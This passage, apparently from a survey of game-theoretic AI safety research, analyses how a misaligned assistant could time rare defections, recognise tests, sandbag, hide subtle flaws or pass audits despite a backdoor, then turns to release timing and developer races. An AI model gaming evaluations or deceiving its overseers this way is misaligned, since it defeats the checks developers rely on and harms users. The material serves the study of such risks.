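A misaligned assistant chooses a lower rate of defection when there are more tests, so it defects about once on average during testing, however many tests the company runs. The chance that it never defects during testing stays close to 1/*e*, or 37 per cent. More tests therefore hardly improve the company's chance of catching it, but doubling the number of tests roughly halves the harm it causes after passing. Without any tests, the company would deploy an assistant that, if misaligned, defects all 10,000 times.

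Chen and colleagues call the two benefits screening, which keeps misaligned systems out, and disciplining, which makes the ones that get through behave better. A company that reports only its clean record is claiming that its tests keep misaligned systems out, but in this version the tests' benefit comes mostly from disciplining.

### What the system gets from compliant use

The constant 37 per cent depends on the assistant placing zero value on compliant use. Suppose compliant use is worth *u* per task, while a defection is still worth 1 and not being deployed is worth 0. The payoff per use is then (1 − *p*)^*N* × [*p* + (1 − *p*)*u*], and Kovařík and colleagues give the best defection rate as *p* = 1 − *N*/[(*N* + 1)(1 − *u*)]. If *u* is at least 1/(*N* + 1), the formula gives zero or less, and the assistant never defects.

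To see why, suppose an assistant that always complies began to defect at a small rate. It would gain 1 − *u* on each use where it defected, but its chance of failing the tests would rise by about *N* times that rate, and failure would forfeit *u* on every use. Defecting is worthwhile only if 1 − *u* is greater than *Nu*. With 1,000 tests, an assistant that values a compliant use at a thousandth of a defection would always comply, in the tests and afterwards, despite preferring to defect.

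A slight dislike of compliant use has the opposite effect. If *u* is −0.001, the assistant defects about once in 500 tasks and has a 14 per cent chance of passing. If *u* is −0.01, its chance of passing is below 1 in 50,000. Chen and colleagues assume such a dislike throughout their main analysis, as a worst case of misalignment, and prove that the probability of catching the misaligned system then approaches 1 as the number of tests grows. Such a system has little reason to behave well in tests to get deployed, because it also dislikes behaving well once deployed.

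The conclusion about testing therefore depends on a difference of about 0.002 in *u*, which separates a system that always passes and never defects from one that usually fails. Nobody can measure an AI system's preferences that precisely, if it has them. *u* could be positive, because a system with long-term aims might value being in use at all, or negative, because the system might be helping a project it opposes. The model doesn't determine which is more likely.

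The model also gives every task the same stakes. Suppose compliant use is worth 0.01, so that the assistant never defects on ordinary tasks, but one task in 100,000, in both tests and use, offers a defection worth 100. The assistant's best plan is to defect whenever it meets that task. It still has a 99 per cent chance of passing, because 1,000 tests are unlikely to include the task. The task has an almost 10 per cent chance of coming up in 10,000 uses. Perfect behaviour on ordinary work is therefore weak evidence of how the assistant will behave on rare tasks with high stakes, even when tests and use look identical.

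### Keeping to the rule

The company's rule of deploying only after a perfect record is a commitment, as in the leader-follower games, and it may be hard to keep. Suppose one vulnerable program costs the company as much as 100 secure ones earn. A misaligned assistant that defects once in 1,001 tasks is then still profitable, since its 1,000 secure programs earn ten times what the vulnerable one costs. If the assistant fails one test, the company will be tempted to deploy it anyway, and an assistant that expects this has less reason to behave.

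Chen and colleagues also analyze the case where the company cannot commit in advance. In equilibrium, a misaligned system that values deployment highly enough defects just often enough that the company gains nothing, on average, from deploying it. With the costs above, that is once in 101 tasks. The company then does as well as if it could identify aligned systems and deploy only those. A company that can commit can do better, because it can also profit from misaligned systems that it has disciplined.

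A company could also try to create the uncertainty without making the system forget. It could draw a number from 0 to 1,000 at random, run that many tests and then deploy the system if the record is clean. The system remembers every earlier task but doesn't know whether the next one is real. If it dislikes compliant use, waiting only makes it worse off, so it defects on the first task, and the company catches it unless the number drawn was 0. But the scheme works only if the company will deploy an untested system whenever it draws 0. Chen and colleagues prove that without such a commitment, testing a system with perfect recall leaves the company no better off than acting on its prior odds. At some point, the company would have to deploy the system knowing that it is certain to defect if misaligned. Imperfect recall requires a milder commitment, because the company only has to turn away a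 system that it might profitably have used.

A system that forgets, and so cannot tell where it is, must estimate whether its current task is a test. Some ways of making that estimate would lead it to depart from the rate it would have chosen in advance. Chen and colleagues assume that the system keeps to its advance plan, which seems reasonable for a capable strategist but is a further assumption about how an AI system reasons.

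### When the system can recognise some tasks

If a misaligned system always recognises tests, it complies in all of them and defects in every real use, so the probability of misalignment stays at 50 per cent however many such tests it passes. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that if a system can recognise an evaluation and adapt to it, no amount of sampling its behaviour there can establish which policy it follows elsewhere. The paper includes a constructed example, a version of the open-weights model Llama-3 that passes standard audits like an aligned model but follows a different policy outside them.

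Tests of ability are still somewhat useful when a system may behave differently under test, because it can hide a skill but cannot fake one. Kovařík and colleagues note that such tests can still show that a system is at least good enough for a task, which helps if the concern is that an incompetent system will write vulnerable code. The tests cannot show that a system lacks a dangerous skill. In *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025), the evaluator rejects a system as too dangerous if its total performance exceeds a threshold, which gives a misaligned system a reason to underperform.

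*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) builds a theory on the same asymmetry. In one example, a developer must decide what to permit a system to do after an evaluation, without knowing how capable the system is or how far its aims differ from the developer's. If more capable systems are also better aligned, the developer can do as well as if it knew both facts, because a badly aligned system cannot fake the ability that would earn it wider permissions. If more capable systems are worse aligned, they can pretend to be weak, and the developer can do no better than to offer every system the same permissions.

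Most real systems can probably recognise tests to some extent, but not perfectly. Chen and colleagues analyse a system that sometimes sees conclusive evidence of whether it is being tested and otherwise learns nothing. Their formula gives the following results for 1,000 tests and an assistant that places no value on compliant use.

| What a misaligned assistant recognises | Chance of passing | Defections in 10,000 uses | Probability of misalignment after a clean record |
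|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37% | 10 | 27% |
| 90% of tests, no real uses | 37% | 100 | 27% |
| 1% of real uses, no tests | 100% | 100 | 50% |
| Everything | 100% | 10,000 | 50% |

An assistant that recognises 90 per cent of tests complies in those and risks defecting otherwise. The company in effect has 100 tests instead of 1,000, and more tests would still limit the harm. An assistant that recognises 1 per cent of real uses can comply whenever it is in doubt and defect only when it is sure the use is real. It then behaves perfectly in the tests, so adding tests changes neither its chance of passing nor its defections.

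With 1,000 tests, this waiting strategy becomes the best one once the assistant recognises about one real use in 1,000. More tests lower that threshold, because they make defecting in doubtful cases riskier. Developers often try to make tests more realistic, which helps with the second row of the table. The third row is harder to address, because it requires that nothing in real use be a sure sign that the use is real. A customer's live database or a software release dated after the tests might be such a sign.

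Chen and colleagues also show that if every signal the system could see in deployment turns up in testing with some minimum probability, enough tests will still catch a misaligned system that dislikes compliant use, however accurate the signals are on average. Testing would also catch the assistant in the third row if its dislike of compliant use were worth slightly more than 1 per cent of a defection. Santos-Grueiro derives an upper limit on the difference between behaviour in evaluation and in deployment, which depends on how much the system's internal states reveal about which setting it is in. In the third row, behaviour differs on only 1 per cent of tasks, but that still produces 100 vulnerable programs.

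### Harm that looks like compliance

In the games so far, the company recognises every defection it sees. Kovařík and colleagues add a third action, "pretend", which stands for whatever serves a misaligned system best without any risk of detection, such as leaving a subtle flaw that passes for an honest mistake. Pretending is worth more to the system than complying and less than defecting openly. The company cannot distinguish it from compliance, so a misaligned system never has a reason to comply.

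The earlier formula still applies, with the value of pretending in place of *u*, but the condition that made the assistant behave perfectly now harms the company. If pretending is worth at least 1/1,001 of a defection, the assistant never defects openly. It passes every test and does subtle harm in all 10,000 uses. If each subtle flaw is worth 0.01 to the assistant, it gains 100 in total, while the best plan of open defection would gain it less than 4 on average.

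Honest mistakes also make the test less informative. If an aligned assistant writes vulnerable code by accident once in 1,000 tasks, it too has only a 37 per cent chance of passing, so a clean record is no longer evidence of alignment. The company would have to tolerate some failures, and a misaligned assistant could hide deliberate ones among them.

Chen and colleagues conclude that their scheme suits tasks that a developer can simulate convincingly, that have real consequences only in deployment, and that people can check. A proof of a mathematical conjecture is easy to check, but long projects with delayed results are much harder, and they suspect that the most valuable tasks may often be the hardest to simulate or assess. They leave out what happens after a failure. If the system expects the company to replace it with another that has similar aims, it loses less by failing, so the tests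 give it less incentive to behave well.

Kovařík and colleagues warn against treating results about a model as results about the world. Their example is the inference that enough tests can make the harm from misaligned AI as small as one likes. This inference fails if the system can pretend or can sometimes be sure that it is in deployment, although the first table seems to support it. They describe their models as illustrations and propose using game theory mainly to scrutinise safety cases, which forces a developer to state whether its argument needs, for example, tests that the system cannot recognise. This use is modest and defensible. The figures of 37 per cent and 10 defections are no better as predictions than the figure of 1 in 20,000 that they replace.

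### Whether the system needs aims

One objection to this approach is that an AI system may not have the kind of aims the model gives it. Kovařík and colleagues reply that their concerns apply to any system that behaves as if it were reasoning strategically, even if it has no consciousness, desires or real understanding. The Volkswagen cars behaved this way because engineers had programmed them to. Selection can produce the same effect without anyone intending it. Kovařík and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers evolving digital organisms wanted to avoid fast replication and checked for it in particular episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate slowly in those episodes and fast in all the others.

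Bergemann and colleagues offer two readings of "AI preferences". In the literal reading, the preferences are the rewards used to train the system, although these are so complex that the result is often opaque. In the second, which follows a long tradition in economics, "preferences" is shorthand for choices consistent enough that an observer can describe them as maximising something. Bergemann and colleagues expect commercial pressure to make AI systems more coherent in the second sense.

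The as-if defence covers some of the results better than others. To comply in recognisable tests and defect elsewhere, a system only needs to detect tests and have a habit for each case, which training that penalises whatever testers catch could plausibly produce. To defect at a rate of 1 in 1,001, it would also have to know roughly how many tests the company runs and what rule the company applies, place a stable value on each outcome, and adjust when the number of tests changes. A system without such knowledge might have a fixed low rate, and then additional tests would catch it, as in the third column of the first table. Selection might also favour low rates without any calculation, since developers retrain or discard systems that fail tests because they defect often.

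Even developers who doubt that their system has aims therefore have reason to worry about tests it can recognise. Santos-Grueiro cites experiments by Needham and colleagues in which language models distinguished evaluations from real interactions much better than chance.

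## Theory: release timing and safety spending when developers react to one another

A developer that has decided to release a system must still choose when to release it and who gets it first. This choice matters most for a model that finds flaws in software, because such a model helps both the people who repair software and those who attack it. *The Oracle's Gambit* examines how long a head start a laboratory should give defenders with a new model.

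### A race to patch or exploit

A defender and an attacker compete over one or more vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that let an intruder in. The contest lasts 48 week-long rounds, and in each round each side attempts one step on one vulnerability. The attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to break in. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, then wait for users to install it. About a ninth of users do so each week, which matches an industry average of 63 days to fix a flaw. An attacker with a working exploit can strike in every remaining round, and each strike does damage equal to the share of users who lack the patch. Once the patch is out, the attacker can often find the flaw more quickly by comparing the old and new versions of the program.

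Each attempt's chance of success depends on the AI model that side is using. The laboratory moves first and commits to a window of *W* rounds, during which defenders have the new model and attackers still have the previous one. A window of 0 is an ordinary public release. The laboratory can also choose an embargo, which leaves both sides with the previous model. The defender's welfare is the negative of the damage, less 0.05 for each step the defender attempts. The laboratory's payoff is that welfare, less 0.05 for each round in which it keeps the new model from attackers.

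The laboratory solves the game backward from the end. After the last round nothing more can happen, so every position is worth 0. In the last round, each position is a small zero-sum game with a maximin value, and those values serve as payoffs for the round before. Repeating this step back to the first round gives the value of the whole contest for one window. The laboratory does this calculation for every window from 0 to 48 and for the embargo, then picks the best option.

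The study covers five models, from OpenAI's GPT-4o to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. If the attacker and defender always have the same model, moving from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raises the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 and hardly changes the defender's welfare (−13.79 to −13.22). If the defender has Mythos Preview and the attacker has only its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, for the whole contest, the defender's welfare rises to −9.47 and the frequency of attacks falls to 0.26.

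*The Oracle's Gambit* attributes this to the defender having more steps to complete. A step that succeeds with probability *κ* each week takes 1/*κ* weeks on average, so the average time each side needs for a single vulnerability is the sum of the average times for its steps.

| Model used | Weeks until the attacker has an exploit | Weeks until the defender ships a patch |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.3 | 34.7 |
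| OpenAI o4-mini | 22.6 | 21.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14.2 | 15.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.7 | 13.2 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.1 | 10.2 |

With the two oldest models, the defender finishes first on average, despite having more steps. The attacker leads only with the later models, because the estimated success rates for writing exploits rise faster than those for writing and testing patches. The defender's longer pipeline therefore only partly explains the attacker's lead. A head start with Mythos Preview puts the defender ahead again, at 10.2 weeks against 11.7 for an attacker with Opus 4.6.

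For that release and two vulnerabilities, the laboratory's best window is 24 rounds, or 168 days. It raises the defender's welfare by 3.48 compared with a public release, with a delay penalty of 1.2. Keeping attackers on the old model for all 48 rounds would add only another 0.27 to welfare and another 1.2 to the delay penalty.

### What the 168 days depend on

Nobody has measured the weekly success rates. Five simulated experts estimated them from benchmark results and the models' own documentation. GPT-5.1 played all five, in roles such as malware analyst and compliance officer. To test the conclusion, the study drew 150 sets of rates for each step up from one model to the next, using the spread among the five estimates as the uncertainty. A head start was the best policy in 80 to 95 per cent of draws. But the spread measures only how much GPT-5.1's answers vary with the role it plays,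 so it doesn't reflect errors that all five roles share, such as reading too much into benchmark scores.

The draws also used a single vulnerability. The median window for Mythos Preview in those draws was 12 rounds, or 84 days, half the headline figure. The model handles at most three vulnerabilities because the number of positions grows so fast as more are added. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, reportedly fixed 271 in Firefox with early access to Mythos Preview. Extra vulnerabilities lengthen the contest when each side takes one step per week, but defenders who run many copies of an AI model at once may not be limited to one step.

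The weekly penalty for delay, 0.05, is also an assumption, and it falls within the limited range where a moderate window is best. Higher penalties shorten the best window in steps. Some head start remains best at every penalty examined, so the case for having a head start is stronger than the case for making it 168 days.

The game also assumes that attackers can get a better model only from this laboratory. It treats other developers as part of nature and assumes they never release anything. If a rival instead published an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and it wrote exploits as well as Mythos Preview, attackers could catch up without the laboratory's release. If the rival's model appears *L* weeks after the defenders' head start begins, attackers catch up by week *L* whatever the laboratory does. The window then protects users for the smaller of *W* and *L*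 weeks but still lowers the laboratory's payoff by 0.05 for each of its *W* weeks, so the best window is never longer than *L*. With a lag of 12 weeks, the second half of a 24-week window would lower the laboratory's payoff by 0.6 without protecting users.

The 168 days therefore make sense only if open-weight models are at least that far behind. The relevant lag is in writing exploits, and it may differ from the lag on general benchmarks. The lag in writing exploits may also depend on the window, since a developer of open models has more to gain from releasing while the leading model is unavailable.

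Suppose a second laboratory has an equally good model. Each can release at once or hold back for 24 weeks, and attackers benefit as soon as either releases. If both hold back, each is better off by 3.48 − 1.2 = 2.28 than if both release. If only one holds back, it loses 1.2 and gains nothing. Both holding back and both releasing are Nash equilibria. A laboratory should hold back only if it thinks the chance that its rival will do so is above 1.2/3.48, or about 34 per cent.

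This assumes that a laboratory gains nothing from having the market to itself. If it gains more than 2.28, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma like the one about testing for another month. *The Oracle's Gambit* leaves competition between laboratories to future work, so its results don't show which of these games developers are playing.

### Teams that trade safety for speed

The best-known model of developers who react to one another is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which *n* teams race to build the first very powerful AI system. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its system works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Winning with a working system is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and seeing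 a rival succeed is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams, so at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The equilibrium is easiest to find if no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. It gains *s* × *e* on average from winning in place of a rival, because either system works with probability *s* and the team values its own working system *e* more than a rival's. The extra risk lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*, because it would have won anyway in 1/*n* of cases. The gain equals the loss at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), and teams choose full safety if that figure is above 1. Adding teams lowers this figure because each team weighs the extra risk only for the cases in which it would have won anyway,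 and those cases become rarer.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the game for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when *μ* = 1, which means that skimping on safety can make up for any lack of capability.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
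|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk, and so does a higher *μ*. More teams usually increase it, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. With *μ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 to 1.3 per cent, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win against four others.

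The three researchers were surprised to find that information increases the danger. Teams are always safest when they know nobody's capability, including their own. Whether it is worse for each team to know only its own capability or for everyone to know every team's depends on the model's parameters. At *μ* = 3 with two teams and full enmity, the risk is 0 with no information, 15 per cent if each team knows its own capability and 30 per cent if both capabilities are public, because the leading team skimps on safety when it sees a rival close behind. In 2013 the researchers thought AI research was close to the no-information case, since nobody knew how hard the problem was. Developers who publish benchmark scores against one another's models have more information than that.

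### When cheaper safety leads to more risk

If researchers find a way to make systems equally safe at half the cost, a safety level of *s* lowers a team's score in the race above by only *s*/2. Giving up safety then raises a team's score by half as much as before, which affects its choice in the same way as doubling *μ*. With five teams, full enmity, *μ* = 1 and no information, each team's safety rises from 0.2 to 0.4 and the risk falls from 80 to 60 per cent.

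Robert Trager, Paolo Bova and colleagues reach a different result with a model that the research group Modeling Cooperation has turned into an interactive web tool. In their model, a safety breakthrough can leave the risk unchanged because developers use it to build more powerful systems, an effect called risk compensation. Drivers may similarly respond to seatbelts by driving less carefully, though some of the safety benefit usually remains.

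A simple version shows how the benefit can disappear. Two developers each choose how powerful a system to build. The risk of disaster is *θ* times the system's power, and a developer's chance of winning is its share of the two systems' total power. Winning without a disaster is worth 1, and losing or causing a disaster is worth 0. Choosing power is equivalent to choosing a risk *r*. Against a rival with risk *q*, a developer's chance of winning is *r*/(*r* + *q*), and its payoff is that chance times 1 − *r*. Since *θ* cancels, the equilibrium risk doesn't depend on it. Setting the derivative of the payoff to zero and then *r* equal to *q* gives 1 − *r* = 2*r*, a risk of one in three. If a breakthrough halves *θ*, both developers double the power of their systems and the risk stays at one in three.

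Safety improvements still reduce the risk if current technology stops developers from building systems as powerful as they would like. Say the limit is 100 units of power and *θ* is 0.5 per cent per unit. Both developers build systems of about 67 units. After a breakthrough halves *θ*, they would like to build systems of 133 units but have to stop at 100, and the risk falls to 25 per cent. Every further improvement lowers the risk in proportion. Modeling Cooperation concludes that safety research may help most when companies are not safety-conscious, because such companies already build the most powerful system they can. The model leaves out the possibility that safety research also moves the limit on power.

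The two models disagree because they differ on what happens when safety becomes easier to achieve. In the model by Armstrong and his colleagues, each team has a top speed, which it reaches by taking no precautions, and easier safety brings careful teams closer to that speed. In the other model, easier safety also increases the power a developer can gain at a given level of risk. A filter that needs less computing time would fit the first model. A monitoring method that lets a developer release an autonomous agent it would otherwise have kept back fits the second, and some of the gain in safety would probably go into more ambitious releases.

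Safety research can even raise the total risk if developers choose between versions of a system. Suppose two developers can each release a cautious version, with a 2 per cent risk of disaster, or a full version with a higher risk. Enmity is 0.5. Each developer wins half the time if both release the same version, and a full version beats a cautious one 70 per cent of the time. As in the earlier race, only the winner's system can cause a disaster.

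If both are cautious, each gets a payoff of 0.98 × 0.75 = 0.735. If only one switches to a full version with risk *δ*, it gets 0.7(1 − *δ*) + 0.3 × 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.847 − 0.7*δ*, so it gains by switching when *δ* is below 16 per cent. If both release the full version, neither gains by switching back unless *δ* is above about 26 per cent.

| Risk of the full version | What the developers release | Chance of disaster |
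|---|---|---|
| 30% | Both cautious | 2% |
| 20% | Both cautious or both full | 2% or 20% |
| 10% | Both full | 10% |
| 1% | Both full | 1% |

Safety research that lowers the risk of the full version from 30 to 10 per cent makes a disaster five times as likely, because both developers switch to it from the cautious version. Both also end up worse off, with a payoff of 0.675 each. The world is safer than at the start only once the full version's risk falls below 2 per cent. If the developers had already been releasing the full version at 15 per cent risk, any reduction in that risk would have made a disaster less likely. Lower enmity delays the switch. At *e* = 0.2, both developers stay cautious until the full version's risk is below about 8 per cent.

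*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) reaches a similar result for states racing to deploy a dangerous technology. If competitors are not yet deploying the riskiest versions, risk compensation weakens or reverses the effect of making those versions safer. Modeling Cooperation considers a reversal possible but highly unlikely in practice, since in the model behind its tool a reversal requires a particular rule for who wins and a safety improvement that applies at every level of performance. In the example above, the reversal comes from the gap between the two versions, which disappears if developers can adjust a system's power by small degrees. Real releases probably fall between the two cases. A company can tune a model's refusals finely, but whether to let it act without supervision on customers' computers is closer to a yes-or-no decision.

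The states in *Safety Not Guaranteed* can also be ahead or behind. If they are only moderately hostile, or if the state behind is not very capable, it doesn't use the risky technology until it has caught up. If they are highly hostile and the state behind is close to the leader's level, it cuts corners on safety, and the shared risk falls when it draws level. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a laboratory study, offers some support for the predicted behaviour of those behind. Participants who were behind chose unsafe development more readily, and participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. Attitudes to risk alone did not explain the pattern. The experiment used a stylised game that left out the boards and regulators to which executives of large companies answer.

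### Rivals who can watch each other

In Armstrong's race, each team chooses its safety level once, so teams cannot respond to a rival's restraint and can use information only to judge how close the race is. Later models let developers observe each other and react, which changes the value of information.

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms in that position. Each keeps scaling up its technology until it stops for good. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's, and the more advanced of the two technologies determines the risk of a disaster that ends all profits. The risk comes from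 developing the technology, so it ends once both firms stop.

If each firm sees at once when the other stops scaling, then in every equilibrium both stop by the point where another month of scaling, with the rival stopped, would raise a firm's profits by a smaller percentage than the month's risk of disaster. For example, if another month would add 2 per cent to profits, both firms stop by the time the risk reaches 2 per cent a month. A firm is willing to stop there because its rival will see it stop and prefer to stop too. Neither firm stops earlier than a monopolist would.

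This reasoning fails if firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. A firm that stops may fall behind for a long time before its rival notices, so there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. Fudenberg and Koh let each firm suspect that its rival is a type that never stops. If the suspicion is strong, both race until disaster in every equilibrium. If it is moderate, both stopping at once and both racing forever are equilibria. As detection gets faster, outcomes can then get worse before they get better, because a firm that will soon find out whether its rival has stopped is tempted to wait and stop second.

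In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can pause and resume development. Safety knowledge advances at a steady speed, slower than the firms' top speed, and there is a risk of disaster only while the leading firm's capability is ahead of it. Suppose both firms' profits grow by 10 per cent a year if both race, and safety advances at half of top speed. If both keep level with safety instead, their profits grow by 5 per cent a year without risk. Racing therefore adds 5 points of growth. If being ahead of safety carries a constant yearly risk, both firms do better by keeping level when that risk is above 5 per cent. If safety advances at 80 per cent of top speed, the threshold falls to 2 per cent.

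An outcome that is better for both firms need not be an equilibrium. When the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not. At intermediate risk both are equilibria, and at high risk only restraint is. Faster safety progress widens the range of risk in which firms can sustain restraint and narrows the range in which racing is an equilibrium, though racing can remain one even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can. Risk compensation happens here too, but it does no harm because restrained firms develop AI exactly as fast as safety advances. They turn every gain in safety into faster development, and the risk stays at zero.

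A firm that can hide its progress before deployment can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes defecting more attractive. This result is more useful to a planner than the 2013 result about information, because developers release models repeatedly and watch each other closely. The two results concern different kinds of information, though, since a developer is reassured to learn that a rival has slowed down but may not be reassured to learn that it is close behind.

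### Safety budgets and limits on speed

Firms do not choose how much to spend on safety in either of Fudenberg and Koh's models. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models a two-player race to artificial general intelligence, lists the same omission among its limits and leaves adding that choice to companion work. Models that omit safety spending decisions can show when developers slow down, but not whether a developer under pressure cuts its safety team.

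*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) examines how the price of computing power affects safety when developers choose their own safety spending. For equally placed developers, more expensive computing power improves safety if and only if performance scales faster than safety does. A large enough subsidy to a single developer can make a disaster arbitrarily unlikely. Smaller subsidies typically help if the developer is much more safety-conscious than its rivals, but often make things worse if it is only somewhat more so. To tell which case applies, a government would have to know how a company's concern for safety compares with its rivals'.

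*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to quantify these effects. In its model, three laboratories divide their computing power between capability research, safety research and customers. The dangerous period begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. If the laboratories race, this period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. Under a common rule on research spending, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, it lasts 69 months and the chance is 4.1 per cent. Raising every laboratory's safety share from 5 to 25 per cent of its computing power, without limiting speed, lowers the chance only to 53.6 per cent.

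The 18 months and the 75 per cent are inputs that Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also fits the competitive motive to the assumed behaviour. Without a contest for first place, a laboratory in the model would wait another month whenever doing so cut its measure of accumulated danger by at least 0.0075. At racing speed, a month's delay would cut it by 0.083, so the contest has to explain why laboratories don't wait. Competition therefore plays a large role because Gan assumes that laboratories would devote half of their computing power to research despite such a danger. No strength of competition reproduces that assumption if the period is shorter than about 13 months or the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 per cent.

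The common rule is also more drastic than it sounds. Computing power doubles every six months in the model, so halving the share used for research lengthens the period only from 18 to 22 months. By Gan's formula, lengthening it to 69 months means cutting research from 50 per cent of computing power to about 0.06 per cent. Laboratories would keep doubling their computing power for almost six years while using hardly any of it for research, and investors probably wouldn't pay for that.

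If one laboratory adopts the common rule alone, its rivals slow down only part of the way. In September 2026, six companies accepted safety controls and audits under a voluntary White House accord. The accord does not limit speed, and in the model each laboratory still gains as much from speeding up as it did before.

Gan also considers a world in which every laboratory publishes its capability findings immediately. No laboratory can then get ahead, and each one's research moves everyone's frontier, so each bears all of the danger it adds. The laboratories therefore slow to the pace the common rule would set, even without the rule. He notes that real releases are delayed, that laboratories keep some research private, and that foreign rivals can read what others publish. The danger in his model is an AI system that pursues goals its developers did not intend, and there are no attackers. In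 the release game the danger is attackers with a better model, and immediate publication would give them that model on the same day as defenders.

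## Theory: what equilibrium models omit even when every player reacts

Most of the models of attackers, AI systems and rival developers described so far predict behaviour by assuming that each side plays a best response to the others. This is more realistic than assuming that the other side doesn't act strategically, but the predictions can still be wrong. When they are, how much a planner loses depends on what the model left out.

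### Opponents who don't play their part

Suppose a developer has two safeguards and can run only one each day. One is a general filter that gives some protection on both the API and the app, and the other is a specialised monitor that works very well on the API but does nothing on the app. Attackers choose a route without knowing which safeguard is running.

| | Attackers use the API | Attackers use the app |
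|---|---|---|
| General filter | Developer 2, attackers 6 | Developer 4, attackers 2 |
| Specialised monitor | Developer 6, attackers 0 | Developer 0, attackers 4 |

The payoffs come from a game by the economist Robert Aumann, which is the starting point of *Competitive Safety Analysis* (Tennenholtz, 2011). In its only Nash equilibrium, both sides choose by tossing a fair coin, and each averages 3. The attackers then do equally well on either route, so they have no particular reason to keep tossing the coin. If they always use the app, the coin-tossing developer averages only 2.

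The maximin plan is to run the general filter on three days in four. The developer then averages 3, the equilibrium payoff, whether attackers use the API (0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 6) or the app (0.75 × 4).

Tennenholtz proves that this happens in every game with two players and two choices each, provided that no choice is always worse than the other, a player's two choices never tie, and the maximin plan is a mixture. In such games, the equilibrium and maximin payoffs both depend only on the planner's own payoffs. A developer who plans for the worst case doesn't need to know what attackers want or how well they reason, and so doesn't need a model of their reactions.

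In other games, the guaranteed payoff is lower than the equilibrium payoff. In another of Tennenholtz's examples, the equilibrium gives the planner 52 and the maximin plan guarantees 50. Many planners would accept the lower average, because the equilibrium plan can earn as little as 45 if the opponent deviates. When a large number of users share two communication lines, the slower at least half as fast as the other, a user can guarantee about eight ninths of the equilibrium payoff. In a sealed-bid auction with many bidders, a bidder can guarantee only about 37 per cent of the equilibrium payoff.

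Worst-case planning loses the most when the planner could influence what others do. In the inspection game described earlier, a worst-case planner never inspects, because the customer might cheat anyway, and gets a payoff of 1 instead of 2.5. Similarly, a laboratory that plans for the worst case releases its model at once, because its rival might do so, and loses what both would gain by holding back.

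Even in Aumann's game, the developer can gain by influencing attackers. If it publicly commits to using the general filter on 51 per cent of days, attackers do slightly better through the API. The developer averages 3.96 if they use the API and 2.04 if they use the app anyway. The commitment therefore beats a certain payoff of 3 only if attackers are more likely than not to respond as predicted. A developer with no evidence about its attackers has little reason to make it.

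A worst-case planner also gives up what it could learn during play. *Automated Planning in Repeated Adversarial Games* (Munoz de Cote, Chapman and colleagues, 2012) describes a program for repeated games in which payoffs always add up to the same total. The program measures how closely each opponent either sticks to its last choice or responds to another player's, then looks for one to cooperate with at the expense of the rest. Against the entrants in a tournament of the Lemonade Stand Game, a three-player game of choosing locations, it finished ahead of the actual winner without any communication between players. Even in a Nash equilibrium, two players may gain by changing strategy together. A developer could lose from such cooperation if attackers build on one another's methods.

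### Opponents who reason imperfectly

A planner may expect attackers to react less effectively than a best response would, and field records suggest that many do. Ortega and Legg simulated four slot machines that differ only in one number, *β*, which sets where each machine falls on a scale from hostile through indifferent to friendly.

Each machine starts with a baseline probability *Q*(*z*) for each action *z*. It then learns the player's strategy and multiplies each baseline probability by e^(*βU*(*z*)), where *U*(*z*) is the player's average payoff if the machine does *z*, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At *β* = 0 the probabilities don't change. A positive *β* makes actions that help the player more likely, and a negative *β* makes them less likely. The further *β* is from 0, the stronger the reaction.

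The machines normally place the reward on arm 1 in 40 per cent of rounds and on arm 2 in 60 per cent. If the player is certain to pull arm 1, the chance of a reward there rises to 64 per cent at *β* = 1, and falls to 20 per cent at *β* = −1 and 8 per cent at *β* = −2. If the player chooses by tossing a coin, both placements are equally good for the player, so every machine keeps the 40/60 split.

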